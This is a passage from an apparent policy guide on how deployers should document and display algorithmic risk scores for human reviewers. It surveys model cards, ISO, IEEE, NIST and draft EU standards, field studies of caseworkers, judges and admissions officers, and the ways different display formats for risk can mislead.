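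The usual template for system documentation is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card is a short document with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The card's main innovation was to report performance separately for different groups and conditions, so that readers could see a poor result for, say, older women even when the average was good. The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses.

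Anyone can check whether a developer has filled in all nine sections, but a complete card may still be a poor guide to a single case. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, suppose the developer treats "high" as a prediction that the outcome will occur and the other two bands as predictions that it won't. The system is then right about 45 cases in the high band where the outcome occurred and 795 cases in the other bands where it didn't. Its accuracy is 84%, which is lower than the 90% the developer would get by predicting "no outcome" for everybody.

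A card could truthfully print "accuracy: 84%", but a reviewer with a high-band case might easily read this as an 84% chance of the outcome when the real figure is 30%. The developer usually writes the card before the deployer has chosen its bands or designed its screen. Even with a good card, a hospital or benefits office therefore needs a supplement with its own cut-offs and outcome rates.

### Procedures that an auditor can certify

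ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for an organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and records it uses to run its AI work. An independent body can audit an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the standard covers impact assessment during both planning and operation, so an organisation has to reassess the system's effects once people are using it.

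An annex lists controls, including some on information. The organisation must work out what users of the system need to know and tell them. It must also give interested parties a way to report harm, plan how to tell users about incidents, and determine what it must report to other interested parties. The accompanying guidance suggests telling users the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, when human oversight is necessary, and how and when to override the system.

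A vendor of benefits software may well define "the user" as the benefits office, but the office itself should define it as the caseworker. If only the vendor holds a certificate, an auditor may never have asked whether the information got past the office's IT department.

A certificate is evidence about an organisation's procedures within a stated scope, not about a particular score or screen. The organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. A buyer should ask for that statement as well as the certificate, and check whether it includes the controls on user information. An office that seeks its own certificate can get more out of the standard, because an auditor can ask for evidence of who decided what caseworkers need to know and what they received.

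### Levels that an assessor can test

IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, took a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021, which is free to read (IEEE, 2022). According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), it covers robots, vehicles, and software such as medical recommender systems. The standard grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

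*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the draft standard defined transparency. Information must pass from the system or its designers to a stakeholder, be honest and relevant to the causes of a decision, and take a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. Under the draft, a judge or caseworker who reads a score is a user, and users are treated as non-experts however well they know their own field. A lawyer who disputes the score in court belongs to another group and may need different information.

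*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the levels for users. The last column applies them to the benefits score from the previous section.

| Level | What the user gets | What a caseworker might see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | The number 74 |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant | A manual that describes the score and its sources |
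| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online guide with sample claims to experiment on |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | The entries that raised this claim's score to 74 |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | The score this claim would get with the March payslip on file |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Fuller explanations for an unusual claim or a new caseworker |

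In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described, the levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide the interactive guide without the manual. At each level, an assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present, which is much easier than checking a general promise of clarity. The drafters deliberately set some levels beyond current practice and admitted in 2021 that the techniques needed to answer non-experts' "why" and "what if" questions weren't ready.

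To comply, a system needs to reach only level 1 for one stakeholder group. A recording device for accident investigators could be enough, even if users get no transparency. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and want assessors to report the level for each group with the evidence.

They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment. In one of their examples, a fictional company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and specifies levels 1 and 2 for users. It also records that levels 3 and 4 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. A benefits office could do the same, and it should have to give a written reason if it settles for level 1 for a score that can stop someone's income.

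Even the highest level for users has gaps. Winikoff and colleagues looked at the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, in which clinicians get interactive general information and can ask "why?" and "what if?". The example does not require the explanations to include the system's confidence or the range of cases for which they hold. It also does not cover how anyone would know that an explanation gives the real reason for a diagnosis.

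That last gap matters a great deal for systems that generate text. When Winikoff and colleagues had ChatGPT recommend activities for a city visit, it explained its suggestions better than they had expected. But they found no information about efforts to ensure that the explanations matched its actual reasons. Such a system could pass a test that checks only whether it has a "why" function, even if it invents its answers. The IEEE definition requires honest information, which rules out invented explanations in principle, but an assessor still has to detect them.

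One suggested test of an explanation is to find two cases with different outputs, ask why the first got its output, and check whether the answer names only facts that the second case shares. For example, if one claim scores 74 "because of two missing payslips" but another claim with two missing payslips scores 20, the explanation is incomplete.

The proposed supplementary scoresheet adds a question about how well the system works, which reviewers badly need answered. It doesn't divide stakeholders into groups, because interviews by other researchers had found that people adopt different viewpoints at different times. For example, a caseworker who is an ordinary user in the morning may become something like an investigator that afternoon, when a claimant appeals.

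### What the output means

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) separates three ideas that many documents treat as one. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, and it covers what happened. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which the system operates, and it covers how the system reached a decision. Interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose, and it covers why the system reached the decision and what the decision means to the user.

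Distinguishing transparency, explainability and interpretability helps when a vendor offers one in place of another. The PSA's published formula gives a judge transparency and a good deal of explainability, but little interpretability.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. An organisation chooses which of the suggested outcomes to pursue. These include documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, and interpreting that output in context. An auditor can ask for evidence of each, but NIST sets no threshold for how well a user must understand an output. NIST still plans to produce guidance on explainability and interpretability, and on how people and AI should work together.

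NIST is also revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The three definitions don't involve these topics, but the revision could still change them. A contract that relies on the definitions should cite version 1.0 or, better, reproduce them in full.

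### Two frameworks and the same 1,000 cases

IEEE's levels and NIST's idea of interpretability can favour different displays for the same system. Suppose the 1,000 cases are benefit claims and the outcome is an overpayment. A new claim falls in the high band, and the office is choosing between two screens.

The first screen shows the word "high", the three entries that raised the score most, and a box where the caseworker can change an entry and see the effect. It has the functions that IEEE requires for levels 3 and 4. If she adds the missing payslip, the band changes to "medium", so she learns that the payslip matters. She still doesn't know whether "high" means that one in three such claims is overpaid or nine in ten.

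The second screen shows that 45 of 150 claims in the high band were overpaid, compared with 100 of all 1,000. It has no list of entries and no box. It does much better on NIST's test of meaning, because the caseworker can tell how large the risk is. The screen would earn little credit under IEEE 7001. The rates might form part of the general information for level 1, but the caseworker can't ask why this claim is in the high band.

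The second screen also gives her no way to notice that the score depends on a payslip in her in-tray. She needs the first screen's functions if her main job is to find such errors, but the rates matter more if she has to decide whether the risk justifies a suspension. Most caseworkers do both, so an office could require levels 3 and 4 under IEEE 7001 and add a clause requiring the outcome rate for each band. She could then see that the payslip moves the claim from a band with a 30% overpayment rate to one with a 10% rate.

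### The draft European standards

Standards can carry legal weight under the AI Act. If the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the standards that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing for this purpose at the Commission's request.

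Two of the drafts are especially relevant to reviewers: prEN 18229-2 on transparency (the subject of Article 13) and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight (the subject of Article 14). The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and nobody can rely on a draft for the presumption. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the transparency part covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An entry by BSI, the British standards body, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the oversight part an almost identical scope. Both parts therefore address the provider first and the reviewer's employer second.

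The German standards body, DIN, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The contents list in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more detailed than Article 14. It has separate headings for "output interpretation support for designated persons", for their training material, and for functions that let them disregard, override or reverse an output. Other headings cover reaction time and "overload and conflict", which seem to concern reviewers with too little time or too many alerts.

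The most interesting heading is "testing for automation bias". The heading before it covers awareness of automation bias, and Article 14 mentions only awareness. To test for the bias, a vendor would need some evidence of what people do when the output is wrong.

A heading is weak evidence of a duty, though. It doesn't show whether the final text will require the test or only advise it, whether the subjects must be real caseworkers, or what result would count as a failure. The drafters may also change or drop it in response to comments. An office buying a system now can still use the heading by asking the vendor what test for automation bias it has run, on whom, and with what result.

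Another heading covers oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with a subheading on "limitations on residual risk". If the final text limits how much risk a provider may pass on this way, offices will have a better answer to vendors who respond to every weakness in a score by saying that staff should be careful.

### What professions expect

Professional frameworks apply to individuals. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, tests candidates for its AI governance certificate on a syllabus called the body of knowledge. The edition that took effect in February 2025 lists transparency and explainability together as one principle of responsible AI and doesn't distinguish between them as NIST does. Candidates also have to know about the AI Act, NIST's framework and the main ISO standards.

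The exam tests a governance officer's knowledge and gives the reviewer no rights. An officer who has passed it should know which framework to cite in a contract, but she may never have watched a caseworker read a score, so her certificate is not evidence that the screens she approves are clear to caseworkers.

Psychologists have a more demanding code. They use scored tests to assess defendants, job applicants and parents in custody disputes, and the scoring is often automatic. Under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists who offer a scoring service to other professionals must accurately describe its purpose, norms, validity, reliability and applications. Psychologists who use such a service must choose it based on evidence of its validity, and they remain responsible for interpreting and applying the results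 properly, whether or not a machine did the scoring.

The code gives duties to both the psychologist who sells the service and the psychologist who uses it. The seller must supply several facts, including the norm group behind a decile, which the user needs to know to interpret the decile responsibly. The user must consider characteristics of the person being assessed that could make the interpretation less accurate, and state any significant limitations. Under similar rules, a judge who received a COMPAS decile would learn which population the defendant had been ranked against.

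The association can discipline its members, and many licensing boards enforce the code or something close to it. But they usually act on complaints, after someone has already relied on the score. The code also doesn't cover a software company that has no psychologists. And holding the user responsible can be unfair if the user never got the information. Hospitals and clinicians raised a similar objection when ONC removed the source attributes. An employer that adopts the psychologists' rule for its caseworkers should also apply the part about sellers to its vendor, through their contract.

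Reviewers also have to explain decisions to the people affected. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, names reviewers as a separate audience.

### Full disclosure without understanding

One objection is that a disclosure list measures the vendor's diligence but shows little about what the reviewer understands. A vendor could accurately fill in every heading of ISO/IEC 12792, attach an accurate model card and build a working "why" function, and the caseworker might still believe that "high" means the claim is probably overpaid.

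IEEE's definition of transparency requires information to be in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder, and NIST says that meaningful transparency depends on the recipient's role and knowledge. On either view, a vendor who buries the overpayment rate in an annex has not been fully transparent to the caseworker. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), a technical specification on explainability, gives buyers more precise terms for describing this failure. It lists depth, completeness and the audience's expertise among the properties of an explanation, and distinguishes numeric, visual, textual and example-based forms.

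The checks are weaker than the definitions. An IEEE assessor checks whether a function is present, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks procedures. Winikoff and colleagues come closer to testing understanding, because their assessor has to judge whether the information would give stakeholders an understanding adequate for their goals. But this is still the assessor's opinion about the caseworker, and an assessor with a degree in statistics could easily misjudge what the caseworker would understand.

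Asking caseworkers whether they trust the system would be no better. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers often judge improvements in explanation by how much users say they trust the results. A caseworker who thinks that "high" means "almost certain" might say they trust the system a great deal. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it, and they name automation bias as a possible result.

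So the objection holds against any disclosure list used on its own. Buyers still need lists, because training can't help a caseworker interpret a score if nobody has measured how often claims with that score are overpaid. The list requires somebody to measure and supply that figure.

A contract can then add a requirement about what the reviewer understands. For the 1,000 claims, it might require that, when shown a high-band claim on the actual screen, at least nine in ten caseworkers can say that about three in ten such claims are overpaid. The nine-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, and a caseworker who gives the right answer may still follow the score too readily. But a vendor couldn't meet the requirement by sending a longer manual, and the office could check it in an afternoon.

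## Find out what reviewers need by how they use scores

Watching reviewers use a score gives a deployer better clues about what information they need than asking them does, because people often don't know what they are missing. A caseworker who doesn't react to a score of 12 probably doesn't know what it means, and one who explains away a 19 by citing data the system never had doesn't know what went into the score.

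Decision records alone are hard to interpret. If reviewers depart from a score in a third of cases, they may be correcting its errors, or they may have stopped looking at it and agree with it the rest of the time by coincidence. Reviewers who correct errors need to keep the evidence that lets them do so, while those who ignore a useful score need to learn how it can inform their decisions. Research in child welfare, university admissions and the courts has only partly distinguished these two behaviours.

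### How caseworkers talk about a score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that scores, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of being removed from the home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed the report and reached a view before opening the score.

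The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. The rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Unlike the judge in the bail example, the caseworkers could see these rates, but they discussed only the score. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. Another considered mid-range scores useless.

Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the large number on the dial may have drawn attention away from the rates, or that the rates in the middle differed too little to seem helpful. The rates may also have been of little help because the score didn't require any particular action, so the caseworkers would have had to decide for themselves what chance of removal justified an investigation. A rate of 8% is hard to use without knowing the rate for all reports, or what the county considers high.

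When the score agreed with a team's view, caseworkers said it sounded "about right" and nobody questioned it. A deployer that asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with a score will therefore miss the cases in which the reviewer and the score are both wrong.

Caseworkers discussed the score much more when they disagreed with it. They said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it didn't account for the circumstances. Some of these objections were sound. The tool used nothing from the current report, so the score could not reflect the injury that had led someone to call. Other objections were based on guesses about the tool. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool had no criminal records. They had read those records themselves at the start of the review and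 lost track of which information the tool used.

Training the reviewers once, in advance, was evidently not enough. All of them had attended a three-hour session that covered the tool's data sources, but some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and others didn't know which records the tool used.

Some teams also made a game of guessing the score before they opened it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and, after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8". A deployer could use the same game to find out what reviewers believe the system measures, by asking them for a guess and the reason for it.

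The researchers found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision, and in both the score prompted the team to recheck a doubtful point. In one, which scored 16, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse but then looked again at whether a child's cuts could have been scratches. In the other, which scored 20, the team had relied on an existing referral to deal with an allegation of sexual abuse, but after seeing the score they contacted the colleagues handling that referral.

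A regression found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, which Eiermann and colleagues take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the estimate is so imprecise. Given the margin of error, a score 10 points higher could go with odds of investigation anywhere from roughly 60% lower to 80% higher. Also, even caseworkers who never saw the score should investigate high-scoring children more often, if the score reflects the dangers they look for. If there really is no association, the more likely explanation is that the caseworkers were judging one report, while the tool was predicting removal over two years.

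The transcripts come from one county in the tool's early months, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. But the transcripts include the caseworkers' reasons, which a log of scores and decisions usually leaves out.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar score at its child abuse hotline since August 2016. If the score for the risk of removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Until February 2019, a fault turned some of the inputs into zeros, so screeners unknowingly saw many wrong scores. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

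*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports in which screeners had a choice. The county investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so screeners and supervisors departed from the flag more often when it was wrong. Some investigations of wrongly flagged reports may have been justified anyway, because a report can be serious even if the child's score is low.

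The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. It then offered services in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) analysed 14,475 reports in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, adjusting for the allegations, the supervisor and the month. Among reports with the same displayed score, those whose score was too low were about 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than those whose score was correct. Reports whose score was too high were less likely to be investigated, but by less than 4 points. Screeners may find inflated scores harder to recognise, or they may prefer an unnecessary investigation to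 a missed case of abuse.

The screeners could still look up the correct information in the county's own records. A screener who saw a low score could find earlier referrals there that the system had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, along with the screeners' experience of working without a score.

This evidence alone doesn't show whether the screeners detected the errors in the scores or ignored the scores altogether. A screener who read only the records would also have investigated more of the reports whose risk the score had underestimated, because the records showed more risk.

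Other results make it unlikely that the screeners ignored the score completely. Before introducing the tool, the county investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the flag. Afterwards it investigated 71% of those that qualified, while the overall share of reports investigated stayed at around 45%. The need for a supervisor's approval probably caused part of this increase. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that, with other recorded facts held constant, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a higher chance of investigation, by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners, who had joined after the tool arrived. Most plausibly, the screeners gave the score some weight but relied mainly on the call and the records.

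The fault also distorted a comparison by race. At the same displayed score, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The gap almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the faulty scores, which were more often too high for white children. An auditor who had only the displayed scores might have blamed the screeners for the gap.

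### Two models and one applicant

A score can also depend on an arbitrary choice of model, even when nothing has gone wrong. Models with similar overall accuracy can give different predictions for the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. This is possible because accuracy is an average over many people. For example, two models might each classify 80 of 100 applicants correctly, but only the first is right about Ana and only the second is right about Ben. Accuracy gives the university no reason to prefer either model, but the one it chooses determines Ana's score.

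*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, FAccT 2026) reports a field experiment on this at a selective US university. The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one learned from a single year of applications and the other from two. The models scored about 87 and 88 on a measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above rejected ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

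Two models each gave 19,545 applicants a decile from 1 to 10. The deciles differed for 73.2% of applicants, most often in the middle of the range. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's decile to show admissions officers. This let them test the effect of a higher or lower score without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

The score that officers saw made little difference. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different deciles, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher one and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But with an admission rate of around 4%, an effect of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

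Lee and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for this result. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but disregarded small differences. Disregarding small differences would be sensible, since an equally good model could easily have given a 7 instead of a 6. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it varied the score but always showed one. A group of applications with no score would have helped. The result is still evidence that officers did not simply follow whatever number appeared.

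Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile, but this doesn't show that the scores affected decisions. The models had learned to predict admissions from past decisions, so the rates would probably have risen even if no officer had looked at the scores. Lee and colleagues nevertheless treat the rise as a sign that the scores were consequential.

An officer needs to know, at a minimum, how far such a score might change under another reasonable model, and that it predicts the university's own decision rather than how well the applicant would do there. An officer who takes a 9 as an independent judgement of merit may be counting the university's past preferences twice.

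### What judges do with a score

In Virginia, judges receive risk scores when they sentence some people for felonies. According to Lee and colleagues, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that introducing the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences for those with lower scores. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear.

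The judges may have shown this leniency without thinking the scores were wrong. Young people do reoffend more often, but a judge may accept that and still consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. She would then be weighing the score against how much the defendant is to blame, which the score doesn't measure.

A judge who uses a risk score needs to know how much of it comes from age. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) describes an attempt by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin to reconstruct the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They attributed about 60% of the score to age, and found that 18-year-olds had scores twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. Their partial reconstruction explained 72% of the variation in scores. Still, a judge who sees only "high risk" might take it as a sign of a dangerous character and punish a defendant more severely for being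 young, without realising it.

Many judges may lack this knowledge. Sawyer cites a survey in which 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool, while 22% were "unfamiliar" or only "slightly familiar" with it. The judges rated themselves, and someone who feels very familiar with a tool can be mistaken about it. It would be more useful to ask judges how much a defendant's age adds to the score.

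*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 340 judges with sentencing experience considered a hypothetical case. The same risk information made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. The result held after controlling for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

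These judges used the information, but the experiment can't show how. They may have drawn different conclusions about the two defendants' risk, or they may have given risk more weight for the poor one. If a score makes judges harsher to some defendants and more lenient to others, its overall effect can be close to zero. This matters for interpreting field studies of bail, such as the Dane County trial of the PSA, which found little overall effect, or the Kentucky study, in which judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants.

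### How a score changes the weight given to risk

Many decisions have aims besides reducing risk. A bail judge also has to protect the defendant's liberty, and a public lender may exist to help people whom banks refuse. A score is meant to influence such decisions by changing the reviewer's estimate of the risk. It can also make her care more about risk, perhaps without anyone intending it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an online experiment designed to separate these effects. In it, 2,140 members of the US public considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Half saw a risk score. Within each half, about three quarters made decisions and the rest only estimated the risk.

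No participant both estimated risk and made decisions, because asking decision-makers about risk would have drawn their attention to it. Green and Chen instead used the average estimate for each case as the risk that decision-makers perceived. They could then test whether people who perceived the same risk decided differently if they had seen a score.

For the defendants, they did. If *r* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the fitted log-odds of detention (the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) were:

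- without a score: −2.74 + 0.60*r*
- with a score: −3.88 + 0.87*r*

Seeing a score made people more lenient when they perceived a defendant's risk as below about 42%, and harsher above that point. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of detention is 28% without a score and 22% with one. At 60%, it is 70% without a score and 79% with one. In simulations, this change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

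The effect on loans was larger. Seeing the score lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. If nothing else had changed, the simulated refusal rate would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead it rose to 23.2%, because people who saw a score were less willing to accept any given risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

The participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, so interviews with reviewers might miss the change.

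The participants were not officials, and no real defendant or applicant depended on their answers, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages in a court. The effect also took a different form in each setting, and Green and Chen don't know why. But the experiment shows that a more accurate estimate of risk doesn't guarantee a better decision. A reviewer who sees a score should also know which of her aims it doesn't account for.

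### Are reviewers correcting the score or ignoring it?

Neither description fits reviewers in general. The Allegheny screeners did better than the faulty scores, but they may not have noticed any errors. The admissions officers may have wisely discounted arbitrary differences, or they may have barely looked at the deciles. The Douglas County teams formed a view before they saw the score and usually kept that view, for both good and mistaken reasons.

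A deployer also cannot assume that people will catch the worst errors. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

A deployer that keeps the right records can learn more from its own cases than most of these researchers could. For a sample of cases, it should record the reviewer's view before she sees the score, the score she is shown, her final decision and her reason, even when she agrees with the score. If it later finds that the score was wrong, it should add the correct one. If reviewers never change their minds after seeing the score, that suggests it has no influence. If they change their minds more often when the score is right than when it is wrong, they are probably using it with some judgement.

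This last comparison requires a way to tell whether the score was right. Admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer, so the records can show whether scores change decisions but not whether they should change them.

### The questions a reviewer must be able to answer

The table turns these findings into seven questions. The middle column lists signs a deployer can look for in meetings, interviews or written reasons. The last column answers each question for the Douglas County tool as it was at the time of the research.

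| Question | Sign that reviewers lack the answer | Answer for the Douglas County tool |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome does the score predict? | They treat a high score as proof that the allegation is true | Removal of the child from the home |
| Over what period? | They dismiss a high score because the child is safe tonight | 24 months from the report |
| Compared with whom? | They call a 12 "neutral" because it is near the middle of the scale | Children with scores below 9 have less than a 5% chance of removal; those with a 20 have a 35% chance |
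| From which data? | They explain a score by a factor that the tool doesn't use | Child welfare and public benefits records; the model learned from the Denver area outside Douglas County |
| What can the system not see? | They accept a low score although the caller has described an injury | Anything in the current report, and the parents' criminal records |
| How often does it err in such cases? | They trust or distrust every score equally | About 65 in 100 children with a score of 20 are not removed; the county should check the rates for its own families, including those with no earlier contact |
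| What happens if I disagree? | They change a decision because they expect a supervisor to overturn it | The score requires no particular action; the team makes its decision, which a supervisor may review |

A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong, so to judge whether a score is wrong, the reviewer needs to know how often the predicted outcome occurs at that score, and whether that rate holds for cases like the one she is reviewing.

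The vendor should be able to answer the questions about the outcome, the period and the data. It usually can't supply local outcome rates or say what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the score, so the deployer has to measure the rates and decide how to handle disagreements. In Allegheny County, for instance, a screener could close a report with a removal score of 17 on her own but needed a supervisor's approval to close one with an 18. Screeners need to know that rule to understand how much freedom they have.

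## Choose how to show the score and its uncertainty

The caseworkers in Douglas County had removal rates on their screen but discussed only the large number on the dial. Designers therefore have to choose the most prominent figure carefully, because reviewers may not use the others. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces a similar screen. Its large figure is 17, the highest score among the three children in the report (16, 15 and 17). A caseworker who reads only that figure learns neither the chance of removal nor which child scored 17.

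### Seven ways to show the same claim

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the invented example are again benefit claims, and the outcome is an overpayment within a year. One claim in the high band scored 74 out of 100. The office could accurately show that claim in any of these seven ways. A *natural frequency* is a count of cases out of a stated number.

| Format | On the screen | What the caseworker learns | Error it invites |
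|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 74 | The claim's place on the vendor's scale | Reading 74 as a 74% chance |
| Percentile | Top 15% | Few claims score this high | Reading "85th percentile" as an 85% chance |
| Probability | 30% | How often such claims have an overpayment | Overlooking the other 70% |
| Natural frequency | 30 of 100 such people will have an overpayment, while 70 of 100 will not | The same rate, with both outcomes in view | Picturing the 30 and overrating the risk |
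| Band label | High | The claim is above a cut-off that somebody chose | Taking "high" to mean "probably overpaid" |
| Colour | Red | The same as the label, but faster | Treating red as an instruction to stop the payment |
| Comparison with the average | Three times the average | The claim is riskier than most | Forgetting how low the average is |

A raw score between 0 and 100 looks like a percentage even when it isn't one. A vendor who can't supply real probabilities would do better to use a scale that doesn't look like a percentage, such as 1 to 20.

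Percentiles are even more misleading. The high band begins at the 85th percentile, so 85% of claims scored below it. That cutoff doesn't show how many claims have an overpayment, and it would stay the same if overpayments doubled across all claims. Percentiles always average about 50, while well-calibrated probabilities average the base rate, which is 10% here. A caseworker who read every percentile as a probability would expect about 500 overpayments among the 1,000 claims, five times the real number.

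The word "high" can cause a similar mistake. If the caseworker thinks it means "more likely than not", she expects more than 75 of the 150 claims in the band to have an overpayment, but only 45 do. The other 105 claimants received the right amount, and she can't tell this from a screen that shows only the label. *The case against categorical risk estimates* points out that people don't agree on what level of risk counts as "high", so two caseworkers may interpret the same label differently.

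Colour makes a score seem more urgent without adding information, but it is popular. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) tested ideas for a wildfire-risk app in Los Angeles County and found that 53.3% of participants preferred a colour band, 26.7% a number and 20.0% a descriptive label. The most common theme in their comments on the draft screens was how to interpret the score, so asking people which format they prefer is a poor way to find out which one they understand.

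The ratio depends on which claims the designer uses for comparison. A claim with "three times the average" risk is also 4.6 times as risky as claims outside the high band, where 55 of 850 (6.5%) have an overpayment, and 7.5 times as risky as claims in the low band. A vendor could choose whichever figure sounds most impressive. Readers also struggle with such ratios. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, which summarises research on a tool for assessing sex offenders, reports that prospective jurors neglected or misunderstood the ratios, especially when they indicated low risk.

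The base rate also matters because the same label can mean different things in two offices, even if the tool works equally well in both. In the example, 45% of the claims with an overpayment fall in the high band, compared with 11.7% of the claims without one. Dividing 45 by 11.7 gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 3.9. Multiplying the overall odds of an overpayment by this ratio gives the odds for a claim in the high band. Here that is 1/9 × 3.9, or about 0.43, which corresponds to a 30% chance. In an office where only 3% of claims have an overpayment, the odds are 3/97 × 3.9, or about 0.12, so "high" means an 11% chance.

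*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for flags that warn judges a defendant may be violent. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, only about 11% of flags are right, or one in nine. The paper proposes printing this on the report, along with a statement that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent", which is much better than a bare flag. The proposed label also compares the 11% with the legal standard of "more likely than not". The paper offers this only as an analogy, but a judge could easily take it as a rule for when to act, although the right threshold for action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

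### What the experiments on format found

Research on violence risk shows that mathematically equal formats can lead to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients hospitalized with mental disorders, and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They found that a risk stated as "2 out of 10" seemed much higher than one stated as "20%", and attributed this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. Clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after "20% likely".

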